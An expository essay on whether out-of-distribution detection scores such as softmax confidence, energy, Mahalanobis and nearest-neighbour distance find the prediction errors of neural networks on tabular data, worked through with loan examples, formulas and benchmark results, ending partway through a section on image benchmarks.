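# Can out-of-distribution detection find the errors of neural networks on tabular data?

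## Foreign inputs, wrong predictions and the scores meant to find them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores a machine-learning model's inputs by how likely they are to come from a different population than the data the model learned from. An engineer runs the detector alongside the model, and the highest-scoring inputs go to a person or get a cautious default decision instead of the model's prediction. Most of the methods were developed for image classifiers. Banks, insurers and hospitals mostly hold tabular data, in which each row is a case (a patient, a loan) and each column is a feature (age, income, blood pressure). Neural networks, which compute predictions through layers of numerical weights fitted to past cases, can also run on tabular data, and so can the detectors.

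Models tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, so flagging those inputs should also catch many of the models' mistakes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list anomalous inputs, model uncertainty and unsafe outputs together as things OOD detection should identify. The overlap between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions in a table has to be measured, which requires recording separately where each row came from and whether the model got it right.

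### Two loan applicants

Suppose a bank trains a network on ten years of loans in its home region to predict whether applicants will repay or default, based on income, debts, job history and a few dozen other columns. Two people apply. One has just moved from abroad, has no domestic credit record and works on short contracts; the training data contain almost nobody like her. The other is a salaried employee with a middling income and a car loan, much like thousands of past customers. The network predicts that both will repay, but he defaults and she repays.

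A row is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The prediction for either kind of row can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ID row** | Most ordinary applicants | The salaried employee |
| **OOD row** | The newcomer | Another newcomer, who defaults against the prediction |

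A good OOD detector ranks inputs in the bottom row of this table above those in the top row. Error detection, also called misclassification detection or failure detection, ranks inputs by how likely the prediction is to be wrong, so a good error detector ranks the right-hand column above the left. These goals conflict for the applicants in the story, because a perfect OOD detector flags only the newcomer of the two, while a perfect error detector flags only the employee.

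Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced both tasks to the deep-learning literature, and some later definitions blur them. One definition in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) is the detection of samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Hodge and colleagues treat gaps in what the model learned, even within the region that the training data cover, as OOD with respect to the model. Under a definition like that, the salaried employee could count as OOD because the network's prediction for him was wrong, and "OOD detection finds errors" would be true by definition. The claim is empirical only if whether an input is OOD depends on the population it comes from.

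Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, separate whether an input is foreign from whether the prediction is wrong, a distinction that also applies to tabular data. They hold that an input should be rejected exactly when the deployed classifier gets it wrong, whatever population it came from. They report results separately for misclassified ID inputs, misclassified shifted inputs and inputs from unseen classes. They also point out that the more common policy of rejecting every shifted input and accepting every ID one assumes a classifier that is never wrong on ID data and always wrong on shifted data. Few credit models meet both conditions.

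### What can change between training and use

Whether a model can still be right about a foreign row depends on what made the row foreign. For a row with features x and true outcome y, p(x) describes how often such rows appear, and p(y|x) is the chance of each outcome given those features.

Under **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the bank opens branches in a region with younger, poorer applicants, but an applicant with a given income, debt and job history repays as often as before. The network may have learned the pattern well enough to predict accurately for these applicants, or it may predict poorly because it had too few comparable rows. Hodge and colleagues include equipment and software faults among the causes, such as a module that assumes Celsius where the system assumes Fahrenheit. A similar fault in a table occurs when a partner bank sends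 monthly income for a column of annual income. Strictly, this doesn't meet the definition of covariate shift, because a recorded 3,000 now belongs to somebody who earns 36,000 a year, which also changes the chance of default given the recorded row.

**New-class shift** occurs when rows arrive whose true class was absent from training. Suppose the bank starts restructuring the loans of struggling borrowers and records "restructured" as a third outcome. The network must still pick one of its two outputs, so it gets every restructured loan wrong, however good it is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write that in these cases the model has "no hope of reaching a correct label".

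When all the foreign rows in a test belong to new classes, the classifier gets every one of them wrong. The cell "OOD and right" is therefore empty, and each foreign row that a detector flags is also an error caught. Under covariate shift, the right answer is still among the classifier's labels, so a flagged row may not be an error. Averly and Chao point out that a mildly shifted set may contain many inputs that the classifier gets right, so rejecting the whole set throws away good predictions.

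In **concept shift**, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes. For example, if interest rates double, the same kinds of people apply for the same kinds of loans, but more of them default. Predictions that used to be right become wrong, and a detector that uses only the features will miss the change because the rows look the same as before.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Li and colleagues use "semantic shift" for new classes, as does *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the same phrase means a changed relationship between inputs and target, which is closer to concept shift. Hodge and colleagues use it to cover both concept shift and "label shift", and they count new classes as label shift. Their formula for label shift, where p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not, would also fit a recession that raises the share of defaulters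 without adding a class.

### Six scores

A classifier network turns a row into one number per class, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The penultimate layer, just before the logits, represents the row internally as a vector h(x). Detectors reduce one of these quantities to a single score per row. In some papers a high score means confidence, and in others it means suspicion. In the table, a high score always means the row is suspect.

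| Score | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$ | The class probabilities |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$ | The class probabilities |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$ | The logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$ | Penultimate-layer vectors, and labelled training rows to estimate each class mean $\mu_c$ and one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ |
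| k-nearest-neighbour distance | $\lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert_2$, where $u(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert_2$ and $u_{(k)}$ is the k-th closest training vector | Penultimate-layer vectors, with those of the training rows in storage |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | $\lVert x - g(x) \rVert_2^2$ | Nothing from the classifier; a second network g, trained on the rows without their labels |

MSP and entropy both measure how evenly the network spreads its probability across classes. With two classes, both depend only on how far the predicted probability is from one half, so they rank any set of rows in the same order. Reporting both is therefore redundant for the many tabular tasks that have two classes, such as predicting default or death in hospital.

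Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, define the baseline confidence as the probability of the predicted class, and note that in a binary task this equals the largest probability only if the decision threshold is 0.5. A bank might well predict default for any applicant whose estimated chance of it is above 20%. An applicant at 30% then has a predicted-class probability of 0.3 but a largest probability of 0.7, so the two versions of the score can rank him very differently.

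The energy score, proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), requires no retraining. It uses the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards, a point *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) also stresses. Suppose one applicant has logits of 2 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted", and another has 12 and 10. Softmax gives both an 88% chance of repaying, so MSP and entropy cannot tell them apart. Their energies are about −2.1 and −12.1, and the higher energy makes the first applicant much more suspect. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP, the largest softmax probability, equals the energy plus the largest logit. This sum is −0.13 for both applicants (−2.13 + 2 and −12.13 + 12) because adding the largest logit removes the overall level that separates their energies.

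Liu and colleagues argue that low energy should mark regions dense with training data, because ordinary training raises the logit of the correct class on each training example, which lowers the energy there. This argument is incomplete, because the training loss doesn't determine how low the energy of a familiar row should be. Adding 10 to both logits, as in the example, changes the energy but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Any difference in energy between familiar and foreign rows has to come from the architecture and the course of training.

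The energy score can mislead on tabular models with two classes. Such a network often ends in a single logit z, the log-odds of default. If an engineer fills in 0 for the missing logit, the energy becomes $-\log(1+e^z)$, which is the logarithm of the predicted probability of repayment. The score then marks the applicants with the lowest predicted risk of default as the most suspect, which has little to do with whether their inputs are foreign or their predictions are wrong. A network with two outputs avoids this particular problem.

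*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposes the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a row's internal vector lies from the nearest class mean, adjusting for the spread and correlation of the training vectors. In raw columns, for example, if income and loan size rise together in the training data, a small income with a large loan is far from the mean even though each value is common on its own.

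The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for all classes. Lee and colleagues defend this by noting that such clouds imply softmax class probabilities, so a softmax network's features might plausibly follow them. But other feature distributions are also compatible with softmax probabilities, so a softmax output doesn't establish that the features are Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports that the features of an image classifier failed a formal normality test.

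Sun and colleagues therefore drop the Gaussians and use the distance to the k-th nearest training vector, after scaling all vectors to length one. They settled on k = 50 for a ten-class image dataset and k = 200 for one with a hundred classes, so the user has to choose k. The method stores a vector for every training row, while the Mahalanobis method stores only a few means and one matrix. But it avoids inverting that matrix, a step that can be numerically unstable.

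An autoencoder compresses each row through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on ordinary applicants, it should reconstruct similar applicants well and unusual ones badly. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, a benchmark on hospital records, class it with the density-based methods, which model only the inputs, and contrast these with post-hoc methods, which an engineer can add to any trained classifier. Because the autoencoder models only the inputs, its ranking of the applicants stays the same even if the bank replaces its network with one that makes different mistakes. The squared reconstruction error also depends on how the engineer scales the columns. If income were left in raw currency units, it would affect the error far more than age.

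None of the six formulas uses the true label. Li and colleagues describe the output-based scores as measuring uncertainty about which known label to assign, and the feature-based scores as measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Either quantity might correlate with whether the input is foreign, whether the prediction is wrong, or both to some degree.

### Measuring a detector

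To act on a score, a bank needs a threshold above which it rejects the prediction. Sun and colleagues set theirs so that a high fraction of in-distribution (ID) inputs, such as 95%, passes. This requires no foreign inputs. Researchers mostly compare scores by how they rank inputs.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher suspicion score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 100% means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 50% is no better than chance. The positives are the OOD rows in OOD detection and the wrong predictions in error detection, so the same scores have a separate AUROC for each task.

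FPR95 is a false-alarm rate, the share of negatives that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the positives. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs accepted as ID when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. Swapping the two classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but changes FPR95, so two papers can report different quantities under the same name.

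These measures depend only on the order of the scores. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence scores match its true chance of being right. The second model's scores are the same numbers compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1, which makes them much too high. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the first model. Both models have an error AUROC of 82.

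Selective classification is closer to how a bank would use the ranking. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The model abstains on the most suspect inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it still answers, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. One fixes a tolerable risk and maximizes coverage, and the other fixes the coverage and minimizes risk. Plotting risk against coverage shows the whole trade-off.

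These curves mix the quality of the score with the accuracy of the model, as Bernhardt and colleagues warn. A network that errs on 5% of loans has a selective risk of about 5% even with a random score, which looks excellent next to a network that errs on 20% but has a useful score. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore prefer AUROC for comparing scores. The curves are still fair for comparing scores on one fixed model.

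### Ten loans by hand

In an example with ten loans, A to J, loans A and B come from a foreign population and the other eight from ordinary applicants. The network is wrong about B, C and D and right about the rest, including A, the newcomer who repays. Two detectors rank the ten loans from most to least suspect.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, E, F, C, G, D, H, I, J | C, D, B, E, F, A, G, H, I, J |
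| OOD AUROC | 100 | 62.5 |
| OOD FPR95 | 0% | 50% |
| Error AUROC | 61.9 | 100 |
| Error FPR95 | 57.1% | 0% |
| Error rate after rejecting two rows | 25% | 12.5% |

The OOD AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one foreign and one ordinary loan, in which the foreign loan ranks higher. Two foreign loans and eight ordinary ones make 16 pairs. Detector 1 ranks the foreign loan higher in all 16, so its AUROC is 100%. Detector 2 ranks B above six ordinary loans and A above four, so its AUROC is 10 of 16, or 62.5%.

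The error AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one wrong and one right prediction, in which the detector ranks the wrong one higher. Three wrong predictions and seven right ones give 21 pairs. Detector 1 ranks B above six of the right predictions, C above four and D above three. That is 13 of the 21 pairs, so its error AUROC is 61.9%. Detector 2 ranks all three wrong predictions above every right one, so its error AUROC is 100%.

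With so few positives, catching 95% of them means catching all of them. Detector 1 finds the last error at D, after flagging four of the seven correct predictions (A, E, F and G). Detector 2 finds the last foreign loan at A, after flagging four of the eight ordinary loans. If ID loans were the positive class instead, detector 2's OOD FPR95 would be 100%. It would have to pass all eight ordinary loans, including C, which it ranks as most suspicious, so both foreign loans, A and B, would pass too.

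The network is wrong about three of the ten loans. Suppose the bank now passes the two most suspect loans to a loan officer, for a coverage of 80%. Detector 1 rejects A and B, but the network was right about one of them, so two errors remain among the other eight loans. Detector 2 rejects C and D, which leaves one error. Rejecting a third loan lowers the error rate to zero with detector 2 but raises it from 25% to 28.6% with detector 1, because the third loan on detector 1's list is E, which the network got right.

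If A and B instead belong to a class absent from the network's training data, the network's prediction for A is also wrong. Both detectors still rank the inputs as before, but detector 1's error AUROC rises from 61.9 to 79.2, while detector 2's falls to 91.7. After two rejections, the error rate is 25% with either detector.

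## Why a foreign row and a wrong prediction can come apart

In the ten-loan example, detector 1 ranked the two foreign loans above all the ordinary ones, as a perfect OOD detector should, but those two loans included only one of the network's three errors. Two foreign loans in ten is probably a larger share than most lenders see in a normal month. With fewer foreign rows, a perfect OOD detector finds an even smaller share of the errors.

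### The errors a perfect detector leaves behind

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 9,800 from a familiar population and 200 from a foreign one. The network is wrong on 10% of the familiar rows and 30% of the foreign rows, so it makes 980 errors on the first group and 60 on the second, 1,040 in total. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 200 foreign rows. It catches 60 errors, 5.8% of the total, and also flags 140 rows that the network predicted correctly. The error rate is 10.4% across all rows and 10% across the rows left unflagged.

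Flagging 200 rows at random would catch about 21 errors, so the detector finds errors better than chance. But a perfect error detector would catch 200 errors with 200 flags.

If π is the foreign share of the rows and e_out and e_in are the error rates on foreign and familiar rows, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of the errors:

$$\frac{\pi\, e_{out}}{\pi\, e_{out} + (1-\pi)\, e_{in}}$$

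With e_in at 10%, the formula gives these values:

| Foreign share of rows | 30% error on foreign rows | 50% error on foreign rows | 100% error on foreign rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| 10% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 90.9% |

The last column corresponds to new-class shift, where every foreign row is an error. But if only 2% of the rows are foreign, a detector that finds all of them still misses five errors in six. Accuracy on familiar rows matters just as much. If the network erred on only 1% of familiar rows, the share of errors that fall on foreign rows in the original example would rise from 5.8% to 38%. Concept shift lowers this share by adding errors on rows that look familiar.

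Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured what share of a network's errors on images a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated the detector by using the known origin of each image as its output, and tested it with two network architectures on 27 combinations of familiar and foreign image sets. When the foreign images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of just under 93% of the errors. It caught a smaller share under covariate shift and on images that an attacker had altered to fool the network, and in both cases the network had classified many of the flagged images correctly.

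Most of the difference between a share of 93% and one of 5.8% can come from the mix of inputs. The formula gives 93% if half the images are foreign, the network gets all of those wrong, and it errs on 7.5% of the familiar ones. If only 2% of the images were foreign, the share for the same network would be 21%. Low proportions of foreign images are more relevant to a deployed system because, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, most of its inputs come from classes it has seen.

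The error rate on foreign inputs also depends on how foreign they are. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. At the mildest step, a perfect OOD detector would reject about four correct predictions for every error.

The ceiling assumes that the bank reviews only the foreign rows and that all errors count equally. If loan officers can review 1,000 applications, 800 of those will be familiar, and a perfect OOD detector may rank the familiar ones in any order. A score that is mediocre at finding foreign rows can therefore find more errors, as detector 2 did. If an error on a foreign row cost the bank ten times as much as one on a familiar row, the perfect OOD detector would prevent 38% of the cost while still catching only 5.8% of the errors.

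### Ambiguous rows in the middle of the data

The errors on familiar rows needn't be on unusual-looking rows. Take a single feature x and two equally common classes, whose values follow bell curves with unit variance, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a row belongs to the upper class:

$$p(+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

The best possible classifier predicts the upper class whenever x is above zero. It is wrong half the time at x = 0, but at x = 3 its error probability is only 1/(1+e⁶), about 0.25%. A distance-based score still ranks x = 3 as more suspect, because x = 3 lies two standard deviations from the nearest class mean and x = 0 lies one. A density-based score gives the same order, because rows near 0 are about nine times as common as rows near 3.

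The disagreement isn't confined to these two points. Over the whole population the best classifier errs on 15.9% of rows. Ranking rows by their true chance of error gives an error AUROC of about 80, while ranking them by distance to the nearest class mean gives about 50, which is no better than chance. (Nothing gets much above 80 here, because the outcome for a given x is itself partly random.)

The result depends on how much the classes overlap. With means at −4 and +4, the ambiguous rows near zero would lie four standard deviations from both means, and the distance score would flag them. Photographs of cats and trucks are probably closer to this well-separated case. Loans are closer to the overlapping case, since applicants with nearly identical records often have different outcomes.

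The classic rule for abstaining, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, uses only the chance of error. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong prediction and c for an abstention. Predicting the most likely class has an expected penalty of $1 - \max_y p(y|x)$, so the model should abstain when that exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. With c = 0.2, the model predicts the positive class when its probability is above 0.8, predicts the negative class when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. In the Gaussian example, it would abstain between about −0.69 and 0.69 and make a prediction at x = 3. The probabilities don't have to be exact, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

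Chow's rule needs probabilities that fall on the right side of the threshold, and Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities contain significant error, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). Thresholding the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is Chow's rule with the network's estimates in place of the true probabilities, and those estimates can easily be wrong on foreign rows.

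Is there a rule that handles both problems? Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive one for a system that pays for errors on ID rows and also pays for every foreign row it accepts. It should reject a row when

$$a\,\bigl(1-\max_y p_{in}(y|x)\bigr) + b\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} > c,$$

where the constants a, b and c depend on the costs, the foreign share and how many rows the system may reject. Setting b to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting a to zero gives pure OOD detection. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) likewise concludes that a single uncertainty score isn't enough, and reports gains from combining two existing ones. The second term is hard to obtain, however. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no method can reliably learn the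 best strategy from ID data alone without further assumptions about the distributions.

The rule also penalizes accepting a foreign row when the prediction is right. That makes sense for new classes, where the prediction is always wrong. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in both populations. If an accepted row is penalized only when its prediction is wrong, Chow's rule with the true probabilities is therefore optimal for both familiar and foreign rows, and it does not need the density ratio. A distance score can then help only by identifying rows where the network estimates p(y|x) poorly, and whether it does so has to be measured.

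### Two classes leave one ranking

Many of the scores that compete on image benchmarks become the same score on a two-class table. A binary network often ends in a single logit z, which a sigmoid turns into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probability of the chosen class is the larger of p and 1 − p, so the MSP score is

$$1-\max(p,\,1-p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{|z|}}.$$

This score depends only on |z| and falls as |z| rises. With two classes, entropy ranks the rows in the same order. Temperature scaling, a common method for correcting overconfident probabilities, divides z by some positive T, which changes |z| to |z|/T but doesn't change the order of the rows. All three scores therefore have the same AUROC and the same risk-coverage curve on any dataset.

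Energy with a zero filled in for the missing logit gives a different order, because it falls steadily as z rises. Here are four applicants, with z as the log-odds of default and high scores suspect:

| z | Chance of default | MSP score | Entropy | MSP score at T = 2 | Energy with a zero logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.38 | −0.31 |
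| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.18 | −3.05 |

MSP, entropy and temperature-scaled MSP all rank the third applicant highest and the first applicant lowest. Energy ranks the first applicant highest, even though that applicant has the network's most confident prediction. Energy also ranks every applicant predicted to repay above every applicant predicted to default.

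This is partly due to how the sigmoid's single output z is converted into two logits. Logits of −z/2 and z/2 give the same probabilities as 0 and z, but the energy becomes $-\log(2\cosh(z/2))$, which falls as |z| rises and therefore ranks the rows exactly as MSP does. The same network can thus have two very different energy results, depending on a choice that papers may not mention.

With three or more classes, the scores can rank inputs differently. For example, one input might have class probabilities of 0.58, 0.42 and essentially 0, and another 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. MSP ranks the first as more suspect, while entropy ranks the second as more suspect because its remaining probability is spread over two classes. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the largest probabilities to 0.54 and 0.46, so MSP then also ranks the second as more suspect. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, which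 leaves much more room for such differences, so a gain from one output-based score over another on ImageNet may not carry over to a table of loans.

Studies of two-class tables can still list equivalent scores separately. Azizmalayeri and colleagues include MSP and temperature scaling among 17 post-hoc detectors for models that predict death in hospital. On the same model, those two must have equal AUROCs because they rank the rows identically. Distance-based scores can rank rows differently because they use the internal vector h(x), and the scores can also differ from one another on tables with several outcome classes. Energy can differ even with two classes if the network has two free outputs, because it can use the overall level of the logits. Temperature scaling also changes the probabilities, which matters to a bank that sets its threshold at a stated chance of error.

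### Confidence far from the data

On a two-class table, the output-based scores can help find errors only if |z| is small where the network is likely to be wrong. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, the usual architecture, become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. |z| can therefore be large there even when the prediction is wrong.

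A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network's logits are Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. The possible patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions. If a row x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays in one region, because there are only finitely many and it can't return to a convex region it has left. From there, each logit changes linearly with α, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of one class approaches 1.

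The theorem holds for almost every starting row, as long as no region's V has two identical rows, which would mean that two classes' logits respond in the same way to every feature. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. A temperature doesn't help, because the gap between logits still grows forever after being divided by a constant.

Data-entry faults rarely scale a whole row, but *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to scaling one feature while the others stay fixed. The extension requires that, in the final region, every logit changes with that feature and no two change at the same rate.

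Suppose incomes at the bank have a standard deviation of 12,000, and a clerk misplaces a decimal point so that an income of 40,000 becomes 400,000. The feature moves by 360,000, or 30 standard deviations. If each standard deviation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of repayment, the error adds 15. An applicant whose chance of repaying was 0.5 now gets a predicted probability of 0.9999997, but his real chance is still 0.5 because the typing error didn't change his finances. MSP ranks him among the least suspect applicants in the file, although about half of such predictions will be wrong.

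Distance in the raw columns would expose this row, but distance in the network's internal representation is less certain to. The internal vector h(x) also changes linearly far from the data, so its length can keep growing while its direction becomes nearly constant. A Mahalanobis score can use that length, but the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues discards it by first scaling every vector to length one.

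Images are partly protected from this problem because pixel values have fixed limits. The theorem needs an unbounded space, so Hein and colleagues say it doesn't directly apply to images. Many table columns, such as incomes and laboratory values, have no such limits unless an engineer imposes them. Clipping the income column at five standard deviations would cap its contribution in the example at 2.5 and the probability at about 0.92, which is still too confident but much less so than 0.9999997.

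Averaging several networks in an ensemble is a popular alternative. Ulmer and Cinà prove that under the same kind of condition, an ensemble's uncertainty settles at a fixed level as the feature grows, whether it is measured by MSP, entropy, the variance of the class probabilities or mutual information (which measures disagreement between the networks). That level can be high if the networks disagree, and in their experiment on a toy dataset, an ensemble trained for diversity had less uniform regions of false certainty. But the uncertainty doesn't keep rising with distance, the way one would want an OOD detector's score to.

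Other architectures avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to stored points, give all classes nearly equal probability when the input is far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far enough from the data.

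The theorems don't establish how far a row must be from the training data before their results hold, so they don't show how a network will treat a row three standard deviations from the mean. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the results extend to categorical features, since a job title can't be scaled towards infinity. The argument also doesn't cover attention layers, which tabular foundation models use. These networks are pretrained on many tables and predict from labelled rows given as context, and the theorems don't settle how they behave on rows far from that context.

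A network can also be confident about a distant row and be right. An applicant who really does earn 400,000 will probably repay, as the network predicts. The theorems give a reason to expect output-based scores to miss distant rows, and the scores have missed them in tests on corrupted patient records. But the number of missed errors depends on how often the network is wrong about those rows.

### What the scores are asked to find

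Li and colleagues generalize these problems into an argument against using classifiers for OOD detection. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so it isn't trained to represent what would distinguish a foreign input. They argue that neither uncertainty about the label nor an unusual internal representation measures the probability that the input came from another distribution.

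In their clearest demonstration, they trained a network only on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the internal vectors almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as it labelled real trucks.

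Larger models fail less badly. Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the internal vectors that ImageNet-trained networks produced for familiar and foreign images. This "oracle" uses information that no real detector has, yet it still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder foreign sets. Keeping only the most useful directions in the representation raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so a detector would have to know in advance what kind of foreign input to expect.

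The uncertainty-based scores gave high uncertainty to some familiar images and low uncertainty to many foreign ones. The familiar images with high uncertainty showed several objects, so more than one label was defensible, and the scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 60. Across 14 models and three foreign sets, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the foreign ones. In a language test, a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from a foreign dataset.

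Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies:

| Remedy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Adding a feature-based and an uncertainty-based score | Helped for some models and foreign sets, with no consistent gain |
| Training the network to be uncertain on a set of outliers | Better detection of most new classes, but more than 10% lower accuracy under covariate shift |
| Modelling uncertainty about the network's weights | Became less useful for detection as the amount of familiar data grew |
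| Adding an "unseen" class in training | Worked when the outliers in training resembled those in the test |
| Larger models with more pretraining | Better detection, but over 5% error remained on a hard foreign set even for the oracle |
| Modelling the inputs with a generative model | A better fit to familiar data could make detection worse |

A simple example explains the last result. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, but it gives low density to familiar values such as −2 and high density to foreign values such as 0.5. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more suspect, which makes it the better detector here because foreign values tend to be larger. How common a row is among familiar data doesn't tell us how much more common it is among foreign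 data.

One could object that a bank cares whether a prediction is wrong, regardless of where the application came from. Guérin and colleagues take this position. They argue that OOD detection has only ever been a proxy for finding errors, and that researchers can measure errors directly whenever they have labels.

If this reply is right, I think some of the failures that Li and colleagues report aren't failures.

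A classifier is likely to be marked wrong on pictures with several defensible labels, so high uncertainty on them helps error detection even though it hurts OOD detection. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) shows that the choice of which images count as in-distribution can reverse the ranking of two scores. On ImageNet, the FPR95 of MSP was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, when all validation images counted as in-distribution. When only the correctly classified ones counted, MSP was 16.55% better.

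The same reply applies to foreign inputs that the network gets right. If the network correctly classifies a slightly brightened photograph of a cat, a low uncertainty score is reasonable, even though it fails to flag the photograph as OOD. Li and colleagues partly agree, since they argue that under mild covariate shift many users would prefer a model that still predicts well to one that flags the input.

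The reply is a much weaker defense of the feature-based scores. How unusual a representation is differs from how likely an error is, as the Gaussian example shows, so these scores don't directly measure what either goal requires. The reply also doesn't excuse any score's failure on the dogs that the network classified as trucks, because a confident prediction on a new class is both an OOD failure and a missed error.

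Li and colleagues ran no experiments on tables, but a theoretical example of the same failure from Narasimhan and colleagues applies to them directly. Suppose again that the bank's network can predict only "repaid" or "defaulted", and some loans now end as "restructured". One applicant's true chances are 45% repaid, 45% defaulted and 10% restructured. Another's are 5%, 5% and 90%. A network that has learned the two known outcomes perfectly gives both applicants probabilities of 50% and 50%, because it divides all the probability between those two classes. MSP, entropy and temperature scaling therefore rate the two applicants as equally suspect, although the prediction is wrong 55% of the time for the first and 95% of the time for the second.

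## What the image benchmarks measured and found

Most of the evidence about these scores comes from photographs, and most of it measures only how well a detector separates out-of-distribution images from in-distribution ones. A smaller number of image studies also recorded which predictions were wrong, and the ranking of the scores often changed when they were compared on how well they detected those errors.

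### The standard design

A researcher trains a classifier on one image set and uses that set's test images as the ID examples. She treats every image in a second set, which has different classes, as OOD. She then scores both groups with the detector and reports the AUROC.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) standardized this procedure and used it to test nearly 40 methods. In one benchmark, the classifier is trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. Another 9,000 images serve as the familiar test group. The near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show objects from other classes. The far-OOD sets show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes because their content overlapped with the familiar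 classes.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other classes are "near" them. They therefore grouped the foreign sets by how badly detectors did on them and called the harder group "near".

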